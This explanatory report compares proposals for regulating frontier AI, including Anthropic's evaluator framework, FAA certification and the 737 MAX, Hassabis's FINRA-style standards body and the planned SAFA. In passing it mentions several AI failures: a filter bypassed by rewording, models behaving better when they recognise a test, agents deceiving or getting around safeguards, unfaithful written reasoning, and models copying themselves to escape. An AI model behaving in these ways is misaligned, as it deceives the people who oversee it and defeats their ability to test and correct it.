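Suppose a company called Meridian spends $3 billion a year on AI research and trains a model called Heron with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twenty times the threshold. Meridian tests Heron on the four risks. The results on biology are reassuring, but Heron can break into ordinary corporate networks without help. Meridian adds a filter that blocks requests for such attacks, concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, and releases Heron in March with a system card. No official has approved the release, because the framework doesn't require approval.

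In June the evaluator reviews Meridian's latest risk report, finds that a simple rewording gets past the filter, and publishes its disagreement. The agency now has grounds to act. If Congress has given it direct powers, it can order Meridian to restrict Heron or hold back its next model. If Congress has instead left the decision to the courts, the agency must sue, although it could get a temporary restriction when the danger is imminent.

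Either way, customers have had Heron for three months. Meridian can still fix the filter because Heron runs on Meridian's servers. If Meridian had published the weights, or a thief had copied them in April, an order to Meridian wouldn't affect copies held by others.

The outcome also depends heavily on the evaluator. Suppose the agency's own experts think Heron is dangerous, but Meridian and the evaluator both call the risk low. If Congress has forbidden the agency to act on its own judgment, the agency can do nothing as long as the paperwork is complete and the evaluator was qualified and had proper access. That rule would protect Meridian from competent officials as much as from vindictive ones.

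In his essay, Amodei goes further. He argues that frontier models should have to be tested and audited, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fall short. Congress could get closer to this by requiring the evaluator to review models before release.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei takes as his model, puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. To get a type certificate for a new airliner, the manufacturer agrees with the FAA which safety rules apply and how it will show that the design meets them. It then produces the evidence through analysis, ground tests and flight tests. The FAA issues the certificate only if it finds that the design complies. It also approves the production system and certifies that each aircraft is fit to fly, and it can later order repairs or ground a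 whole fleet.

An airliner cannot fly until the FAA approves it, but under Anthropic's framework a developer can sell a model unless an agency intervenes. The agency's power is therefore closer to the FAA's power to ground aircraft than to its power to withhold a certificate.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every calculation. US law lets it delegate, and under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, manufacturers' employees carry out many of the checks on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's own employees could find that Boeing's work complied with federal rules. The FAA decided which checks to keep for itself and supervised the rest.

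The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX under this arrangement in 2017. Boeing had given the plane larger engines that changed how it handled, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it act on a single sensor's reading. FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know the full extent of the change, and the pilots' manuals left MCAS out. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

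The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019, after many other countries had done so. Investigators for a House committee later blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

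The case shows the risk of a regulator depending on the applicant for information. The FAA's legal power to block was as strong as any proposed for AI, but the agency didn't use it in time because it didn't understand what it was approving. An AI regulator would face this problem more often, since developers keep changing models after release by adding tools, training them further and letting them work for longer. The evaluators Anthropic proposes would at least not be employees of the company they examine, and they could publish their concerns.

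In other respects the FAA has an easier job. It works from decades of engineering standards and accident investigations, and commercial flying has become very safe under a system that relied on delegation throughout. AI evaluators have no comparable record. A model might also recognize a test and behave better during it, which an airliner can't do. Anthropic takes deception by models seriously enough to list it among the incidents developers must report.

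### Licensed private testers

Amodei leaves open whether the testing should be done by a government agency or by private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects, an approach he calls "regulatory markets." The term comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who first proposed the idea in 2019. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic.

In Hadfield and Clark's design, the government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every AI developer must hire one of them. The private regulators write the detailed rules and test the models, and they compete to do this well and cheaply. The government checks whether each regulator is achieving the required outcome and revokes its license if it isn't. Officials therefore need to understand results more than methods,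 and a private regulator can pay higher salaries than a government department can.

Developers also choose their regulator, which gives regulators a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the firms whose securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient regulators by measuring outcomes, but catastrophes are rare, so a lax regulator of frontier AI might have a perfect record until the first one.

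Anthropic calls this problem "evaluator shopping". It suggests that agencies rate evaluators on the rigor of their public reasoning and, where the stakes are high, assign the best ones to developers at random. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators, and they might have to wait before taking jobs at companies they had reviewed. These protections are sensible, but they remove most of the market, because an evaluator that the developer neither chooses nor pays directly works much like a public inspector on contract.

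*The Frontier Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill text from July, proposes a broadly similar system, in which licensed assessors would judge a very large developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Under its definition of an assessment, assessors would look mainly at whether a company manages risk adequately, which is a broader task than passing or failing a single model.

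### Reaching inside the lab

In June Anthropic wanted developers to report on the models they used internally, but its proposed regulator could block only deployment. Amodei closed most of that gap on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The first two of his five principles concern risk assessment and testing.

The first is the duty to assess risks during training and internal use as well as at release. Stanton reported that companies would also have to disclose serious incidents and share key sensitive information with independent evaluators, regulators or both. Asking companies to share this information with evaluators or regulators is easier than asking them to publish it.

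The second principle requires testing by government agencies or by third parties they license. The government could then block commercial releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk to the public. Auditors would also examine the company's defenses. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reported that Amodei wants them to stage simulated cyberattacks to see how well a lab protects its weights.

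If Meridian had never released Heron but had used thousands of copies to design its successor, the June framework would have led only to a paragraph in a risk report. Under the November principles, an agency could have stopped the project. It could also have acted before any theft, the only time when blocking a model protects against a thief.

Before training starts, however, there is no model to test. An assessor would have to forecast the risks from the planned compute, the previous model's behavior and the lab's security. The assessor could inspect security at that stage, but a forecast of the model's abilities could easily be wrong, and a regulator that blocked a training run because of such a forecast would struggle to defend the decision in court. The power to block a model is likely to work better once training is under way and assessors can examine unfinished versions.

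Amodei also widened the list of risks that could justify blocking a model, which he had limited to four areas in June. In November he named biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, then added "other key national security risks", which a government could interpret very broadly. He asked for a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) also says the authorities would use the power through a clear procedure. The November essay is an outline and describes the process in less detail than the June framework.

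The remaining principles cover embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one, and limits on the overall pace of development.

thezvi supported the first two principles but doubted that they would change much. The major labs already test their models before release and bring in outside testers, so a legal duty to test would mostly ratify current practice. What matters, in his view, is who audits the risk assessments and what happens when one is bad. He didn't see how to write a reporting requirement that a reluctant company couldn't game, and he pointed out that Anthropic itself had written one compliance document for California's SB 53 alongside a separate policy that it actually works from.

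Anthropic has begun doing much of what the first principle requires. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it now assesses risks when it trains models and uses them internally. The constraint on the company would come from an outsider's power to reject those assessments.

### What OpenAI has asked for

OpenAI began with a stronger demand than Anthropic's. Testifying to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the license. The agency would apply safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent auditors would check whether models met them. A developer without a license couldn't legally proceed, so the license would have worked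 more like an aircraft certificate than Anthropic's June framework does. Altman didn't propose a threshold or a timetable.

OpenAI published its own framework in early June 2026, eight days before Anthropic's. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's framework set out a series of obligations but covered the pre-emption of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depended. The institute judged that most of what the scheme needed to work did not yet exist, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

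On 9 September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described the statement as a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. OpenAI had resisted it recently, but Altman asked for it in 2023.

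OpenAI's September proposals cover testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reports, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December. The rules would apply only to the few companies building the most powerful models, and OpenAI said governments shouldn't use them to restrict open models. That last condition would be a problem if an open model reached the frontier, because published weights, unlike other releases, can't be withdrawn.

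OpenAI wanted independent assessors to test models, but it is much less clear who would decide whether a model could be released. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, listed "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the requests, which suggests that a model could be blocked. But Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) noted that OpenAI had named no federal bill, and that Congress and regulators would still have to settle the capability thresholds and the evaluators' authority. Depending on what they decide, the gates could amount to a licensing requirement or a formality.

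In an early November essay on the 2028 election, Lehane called for mechanisms to restrict or shut down potentially dangerous systems, according to *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (Jolyen, 2026). In a statement at the end of that month, Altman and Brockman wrote that progress past each capability threshold should require a demonstration that safeguards are sufficient, but they didn't say who would judge it. This requirement would put the burden of proof on the developer, as aircraft certification does.

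| Scheme | Who tests | Who decides | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA certification | Manufacturer, partly through delegated employees, and FAA staff | FAA | Yes, by withholding the certificate |
| Altman's license, May 2023 | Independent auditors | A new agency | Yes, by refusing or revoking a license |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Developer, then an independent evaluator | An agency, possibly through the courts | Yes, on listed grounds, mostly after a violation |
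| OpenAI's call, September 2026 | Independent assessors | Left open | Left open |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Agencies or licensed third parties | "The government" | Yes, and training and internal use as well |

### Objections from several directions

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that regulating one model at a time can't work. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably assess how dangerous a model might become (reported by Common Dreams, 2026). They fear that companies would continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

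Anthropic concedes part of this in its framework, acknowledging that a mature field of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. It asks governments to fund evaluators, set standards for them and build enough in-house skill to supplement or even replace them. Money and training would help with a shortage of experts, but they would do less about Westover and Sheffield's complaint that the experts don't know either. If nobody can measure the danger well, the outcome depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator that must show a model is dangerous will let most models through, while one that demands proof of safety might stop nearly all of them. Anthropic's June framework leans toward requiring the regulator to show danger.

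David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objects that such a regulator would do too much. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling the idea a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China pulled ahead, and noted that the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years to approve a product.

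Amodei is vulnerable to part of this criticism because he makes it himself about medicine. In his June essay, he wrote that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he worried that agencies would hold up treatments that AI discovers. He says AI itself is different because it brings new dangers very quickly, whereas in the fields it speeds up, he fears slow regulators more than missed risks. His argument is consistent, but it leaves open how an AI regulator would stay fast. The June framework avoids a queue by not requiring advance approval. A law that adopted the November principles and made companies wait for test results would need deadlines and a rule for what happens when the agency misses one.

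Sacks also calls the plan regulatory capture, and he has argued that Anthropic's lobbying threatens AI startups. Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", a claim Hot Air quotes and disputes. The $500 million and $1 billion thresholds support him on startups. But they wouldn't exempt a challenger that had grown large enough to compete, which would have to quickly set up the testing and security programs that Anthropic developed over years.

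Capture could also come through the evaluators. Hot Air argues that the outside auditors come from a small AI safety movement that Anthropic's people helped to build and fund. Anthropic would require evaluators to declare their funding, shareholdings, board seats and previous jobs, and would bar those with a financial interest in the developer. Such rules can address financial conflicts but are less useful against shared assumptions, and in a new field most qualified people have worked with a lab. Government evaluators on secure salaries would be the best protection, if the government could hire them.

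The third fear is that officials would abuse the power. A president could delay a model from a company that had criticized him, or rush one through for a donor. But the export-control order that froze Anthropic's models in June shows that the US government can already stop a release without a procedure designed for the purpose. A statute that lists the grounds for blocking a model and gives developers a right of appeal might therefore protect them better than they are protected now, which gives even a company that dislikes regulation some reason to want one.

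Amodei also proposed a more unusual safeguard, which would give anyone facing adverse government action, including regulatory action, the right to use AI at least as capable as the government's. He wrote that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

Limits on officials' power to block models also make dangerous models harder to stop. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, said publicly in November that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft from October. By his account, reported by Common Dreams, the bill would have restricted the government's ability to block models except where they posed imminent catastrophic harm. That standard is much narrower than the "unacceptable risk" in Amodei's essay. A model that is steadily improving its successors, or that might help someone design a pathogen next year, could pose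 an unacceptable risk even if the harm isn't imminent.

### Harsher measures, not yet specified

Amodei considers these measures the right response to AI at its present stage. His comparison with "weaponizable nuclear materials" applies to a later stage, when AI would threaten humanity as a whole, though he thinks this might come "perhaps relatively soon". In a footnote, he gives severe biological risk as an example of what might call for harsher measures, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a biological catastrophe could be far larger than one caused by a cyberattack.

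Amodei didn't describe the measures. Governments decide who may possess fissile material and account for it by weight, so the comparison might imply keeping the most dangerous AI models in guarded facilities or under state ownership, though he proposed none of this. He also didn't say what test result or incident should trigger the change, or which official would declare it.

His reason was that designing those rules now would be as hard as designing the present ones would have been in 2024, and he wanted governments to lay the foundations for a faster response. But by his own account, the policy response was at least a year late the last time evidence arrived. If systems of the nuclear kind are as close as he suspects, Congress could need the next set of rules while it is still debating the aircraft rules.

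## A standards body funded by the industry: Google DeepMind's proposal

Demis Hassabis proposes leaving the detailed rules to an industry-funded body that can rewrite its tests every few months. He published the plan in July 2026 as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Three years earlier, researchers at the company had outlined a far more international approach.

### From four global institutions to one American body

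In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) asked which AI governance tasks might require countries to work together. They grouped these tasks into four possible institutions, each with precedents and an obvious weakness. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the others came from OpenAI and several universities.

| Institution | Job | Precedents | Main difficulty |
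|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about risks and opportunities | The UN's climate panel | Little research to draw on, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance | The IAEA and the UN's civil aviation organization | Persuading states to join, and keeping standards current |
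| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give underserved countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | The same technology can do harm, and some countries lack the means to use it |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers, computing power and models together for safety research | CERN and the ITER fusion project | Getting access to models, and drawing safety researchers away from the labs |

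The governance organization resembles the inspectorate OpenAI had proposed two months earlier, but Ho and colleagues were more tentative. They thought monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult. They also cited estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, and thought countries might eventually explore controls on chips and other inputs.

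In interviews in 2025, Hassabis called for a body like CERN for AGI research, one like the IAEA to monitor dangerous projects, and a UN-like body above them through which many countries would decide how to use the technology. This went further than the 2023 paper, in which Ho and colleagues compared a safety research project to CERN. Hassabis wanted the leading scientists to work together on AGI itself.

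In June 2026, in a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the labs and asked for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" enough to keep up. The framework he published a month later gives one of the jobs on the 2023 list, setting and applying safety standards, to an American organization that he hopes other countries will build on. It does not include a CERN-like or UN-like body. He told Axios he wanted the organization running before the end of the year.

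### What the framework asks of a lab

The standards body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". Coverage would therefore depend on the model, not the company's size. A startup that built a frontier model would be covered, while Google's smaller models would be exempt. Anthropic's June framework, which uses revenue and spending tests, would exempt the startup.

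Hassabis wants the body to raise the thresholds as AI improves, which could exempt models just behind the leaders from testing. For example, the threshold on a test of hacking skill might be 70 out of 100. If the best models score 95 a year later and the body raises the threshold to 85, a new model that scores 75 would be exempt, although a model with the same score needed testing the year before. The body could instead tie the threshold to a fixed level of danger, but that would cover more small developers every year, as a falling compute threshold would.

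Hassabis told Axios that the frontier label would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have", and labs will want a high score as long as it brings only prestige. Once a frontier model can lose access to the US market by failing a test, a developer near the threshold has a reason to score just below it. The body would therefore need to run the benchmarks itself, including on models whose developers say they don't qualify as frontier.

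Hassabis wants the board to include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. He told Axios that independent members, including Turing Award winners, should form the majority, alongside people from industry and government. He doesn't say who would appoint them. Most of the money would come from industry, because the body would have to compete with the labs for scientists and buy enough computing power to test large models.

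The tests would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests related to national security. For AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, assessors could look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. They would also check for good practices such as watermarking AI-generated images, which has little to do with preventing catastrophe.

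Hassabis also wants models to show their reasoning in human-readable text, which could affect how labs build them. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a reader can sometimes spot a bad plan there. A lab might find that a model performs better when it reasons in numbers that nobody can follow. If readable reasoning were required to pass, the lab would have to give up that gain. The protection is imperfect because the text may not reflect what actually led to the model's answer.

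The voluntary first stage, in which labs would submit models up to 30 days before release, would require little of Google. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* noted that the US government was already pressing developers to hand over models a month ahead, and Google DeepMind had joined a government testing program. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a lab could take part by submitting its model a week before launch. Some tests take longer than a month, such as studies of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work.

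The second stage could constrain the labs, because models would have to pass the tests to enter the US market. Hassabis doesn't say who would judge whether the tests were "effective and robust" enough for this stage to begin, what score counts as a pass, or whether a lab could release a failed model with extra safeguards. The framework speeds up the revision of tests, but Congress would probably still have to pass a law to make them mandatory, because a private body can't close the American market on its own.

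The proposal also focuses on the release of models, although Hassabis lists recursively self-improving systems among the coming risks. He does say the body could be "ratcheted up" in an emergency, even to coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

### How FINRA gets its power

FINRA grew out of a voluntary industry group. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the law behind the New Deal's codes of fair competition, including one for investment bankers. The bankers set up a private organization to keep their standards going, but it couldn't make anyone follow them. In 1938 Congress let such associations register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. Brokers could still legally stay out, but Congress let members deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another.

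The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. In 1983, more than four decades later, Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Their fees, which are based on revenue, number of brokers and trading, support a budget of well over $1 billion a year. FINRA's board has more governors from outside the industry than from inside it.

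When FINRA wants a new rule, it files a draft with the SEC, which publishes the draft for comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can take up to 240 days from publication to decide, although some changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

FINRA's enforcement staff bring cases before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel a firm and bar individuals from the business. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Expulsion usually puts a broker out of business, because the law requires membership.

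For decades courts accepted this arrangement because the SEC had the last word. Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, sued after FINRA opened a fast-track case to expel it. Alpine argued that a private organization was using government power without proper supervision. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could continue its case but couldn't expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The ruling was preliminary, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2025.

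In 2022, another appeals court went further and held that the powers of a private horse racing regulator were unconstitutional because the federal agency above it couldn't modify its rules. Congress soon gave the agency that power. A law that set up a private AI regulator would also have to let a federal agency modify the regulator's rules.

The NASD's history also shows how an industry can influence its own regulator. In 1994 two economists reported that dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market the NASD owned, rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. That kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more in many stocks, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police the dealers, who had great influence over it. The NASD separated its regulators from its market and gave outsiders more seats on its board. The SEC could force those changes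 because it had legal authority over the NASD.

### What Hassabis borrows and what he leaves open

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers who deal with the public | Voluntary at first, with a compulsory test later for frontier models in the US market |
| Money | Compulsory fees set by a formula | Mostly from industry, with no formula |
| Board | More outside governors than industry ones | An independent majority, with no method of appointment |
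| Government control | The SEC approves the rules | Federal oversight by an agency he doesn't name |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None at first, then loss of the US market for a model that fails |
| Appeals | Within FINRA, then the SEC and the courts | Not addressed |

Hassabis copies FINRA's industry funding and mixed board, which are the easiest parts to set up. FINRA's authority comes mainly from compulsory membership and the SEC, but he postpones compulsory membership and mentions an equivalent of the SEC only briefly. He also offers no incentive as strong as the dealers' discount, which gave brokers a financial reason to join while membership was still voluntary. Large customers or insurers could create a similar incentive by refusing to deal with labs whose models the body hadn't tested.

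Dependence on industry money would be riskier in AI than in finance because there are so few labs. If the body cost $300 million a year and five labs split the bill equally, each would pay $60 million. The labs could easily afford that, since it is about 0.03% of the roughly $205 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). But if one lab stopped paying after a bad result, the body would lose a fifth of its budget. FINRA can expel a broker without much effect on its income or on the market, but an AI body would be much more reluctant to expel one of five companies with hundreds of millions of users. A compulsory levy would solve the budget problem, but the body would still be reluctant to expel a lab.

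The framework also combines fast revision with federal oversight, and FINRA's procedures suggest that these will conflict. If a federal agency took 240 days to approve each set of tests, the body would have replaced the tests twice before the agency approved the first set. Public comment is also a problem, because Hassabis eventually wants tests that labs can't see in advance, and people can't comment on tests they haven't seen.

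The most workable answer seems to be for the agency to approve general rules, such as which dangers to test for and how much risk is acceptable, and leave the test questions to the body. But this would give private staff a great deal of power over which products reach the market, and a lab that failed a secret test would have good reason to sue.

### A private body or an aviation-style agency

The FAA writes the safety standards for aircraft itself, and manufacturers have a say in how to demonstrate compliance. The proposed standards body would write its own tests, but early on the labs would have a much larger role than aircraft manufacturers do, because they would help decide what counts as dangerous.

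An FAA official can refuse to issue a certificate, but under Hassabis's plan nobody could stop a release in the voluntary stage. In the compulsory stage the body could fail a model, but a law would be needed to keep that model off the market. After the Alpine case, Congress would be wise to let a federal agency review the body's decision quickly. Courts might let the ban stand during the review, because delaying a new model is less drastic than closing an existing company. If they didn't, a lab could release a model that had failed and contest the decision afterward.

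Axios reported that Hassabis and Amodei now differ mainly on who should have authority over the labs. That choice affects what kind of abuse is likely. A president who wanted to punish a company would find it harder to pressure a private body, whose staff he can't dismiss, than a federal agency. But the labs would have more influence over a private body, because they would fund it.

The two schemes differ most when a company refuses to take part. An airliner without a certificate cannot fly, whereas a lab that ignored the standards body in its first stage would lose some prestige and perhaps some customers. In the second stage, the lab would lose American sales of the unapproved model but could still use it internally or sell it abroad. A foreign lab could also publish the weights for Americans to download, even though Hassabis would apply the rules to open models from any country. ITPro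 doubted that foreign companies would submit to American approval, since the only reason Hassabis gave them was access to the US market.

### How others received the plan

Sam Altman called it "a thoughtful proposal from Demis" on social media, Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* reported. Hassabis told Axios that he had briefed the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs before he published, and that the administration's response sounded "very positive". He also said other lab leaders broadly agreed with him. These are his own accounts of private talks, and the administration's support later proved weaker than he had suggested.

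*Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026) collected responses from several analysts and technology executives, who disagreed more openly. An analyst at the research firm Gartner thought self-regulation couldn't work, because companies must put their shareholders first and only an outside regulator can balance that against the public interest. This objection is strongest against the voluntary stage. It would apply much less to a body with a majority-independent board, compulsory fees and a federal overseer, and Hassabis asks for some of these features.

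The strategy chief of Tribeca Softtech expected a FINRA-like body's standards to reflect its members' interests, because members' views tend to dominate the working groups that draft them. But he would rather have imperfect standards soon than perfect ones later, on matters such as how to identify AI agents and evaluate models. The chief analyst at Greyhound Research worried that tests run by the US government would favor intelligence and industrial policy over privacy, reliability and liability, which matter more to the businesses that buy AI.

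The information chief of Acceligence supported the proposal and thought self-regulation could succeed when companies face a shared catastrophic risk. But he preferred a different precedent, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, regularly visit and grade each plant. The grades stay confidential, but executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer takes the results into account.

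INPO had advantages that an AI body would lack. Another accident could have led the government to close plants across the country, so each company had a strong reason to worry about safety at the others. Most utilities also competed little for customers, which made it easier to let another company's engineers in. AI labs might share the blame for a catastrophe, but they compete for the same customers and staff, and a visiting engineer could learn valuable secrets. The nuclear industry also had a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down if pressure from the industry failed.

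### The joint body after federal support stalled

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

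The labs had wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order would have provided it but didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relayed more of The Information's account, which relies on unnamed sources. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea of a public-private regulator. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. If the government later adopts those standards, it will be approving rules that the largest companies wrote.

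SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, decide how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to do enough. If SAFA only wrote standards, it would leave out testing, the central job in Hassabis's plan. It would also look more like the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have.

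Stan noted that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Without a law behind it, the authority would have to rely on contracts and reputation, as the investment bankers did before 1938. Federal oversight would also have helped protect the labs from antitrust suits. Courts have often protected stock exchanges and brokers from such suits over conduct that the SEC supervises, but competitors who agree on their own to delay products can't count on that protection.

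The working group discussed well-known people for the top jobs, though it hadn't approached all of them, and some may no longer be under consideration. The names for chief executive and chairman included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organization METR, and the researcher Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. Christiano knows government testing closely as an adviser to CAISI, but he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a conflict of interest that an independent board would have to deal with.

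李 reported that Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, although SAFA could cover them later if their models reached its thresholds. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers would have little say in its standards. Both the initial gap in coverage and these fears arise because three companies would define a frontier model before their competitors join.

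No established news outlet had reported a launch by early December 2026. The administration was instead implementing its voluntary White House accord. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore probably hire auditors before SAFA exists to certify any.

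### Google after Hassabis's change of role

Three weeks after he published the framework, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) reported on 5 August that he would become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked the reorganization to delayed models and a series of departures. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the division as senior vice president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026).

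Hassabis is still involved in policy. Later in the year, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to him and Amodei when consulting the labs about the dangers of self-improving AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But Hassabis no longer runs the division that would have to submit its models. According to Mathur, the division's new head told the Financial Times in November that "being at the frontier is priority zero", while promising that Google would keep human oversight of AI that helps to build its successors.

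The evidence that Google has adopted the framework as a company is indirect. Google belongs to the group planning SAFA, but OpenAI made the announcement, and the fuller details came from unnamed sources. Google has also signed the White House accord. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported in November that Google hadn't signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, though OpenAI and Anthropic had. The call commits companies to some independent testing and to common technical standards, both of which Hassabis had asked for in July. Google may have stayed out for other reasons, and it can still sign. So far, it has supported voluntary arrangements that it helps to design, but there is no sign that it has publicly committed to Hassabis's second stage, in which an outside body could fail a Gemini model and keep it off the American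 market.

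## Government limits on the pace of development

A lab that passed the tests Hassabis proposes could start training its next model the same day. His framework allows for a coordinated slowdown only in an emergency. Other people at the frontier labs asked for more during 2026, and by November Amodei wanted Congress to limit the pace of AI development by law.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to learn how to control stronger systems, he wrote, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He wrote that even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the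 time for safety work.

### Why the labs say they can't slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs would both rather slow down together than race. A lab that races can win its rival's customers and researchers if the rival slows down, and avoids falling behind if the rival races, so both race. A rule that binds both would let them slow down together, which is the labs' main reason for involving a government.

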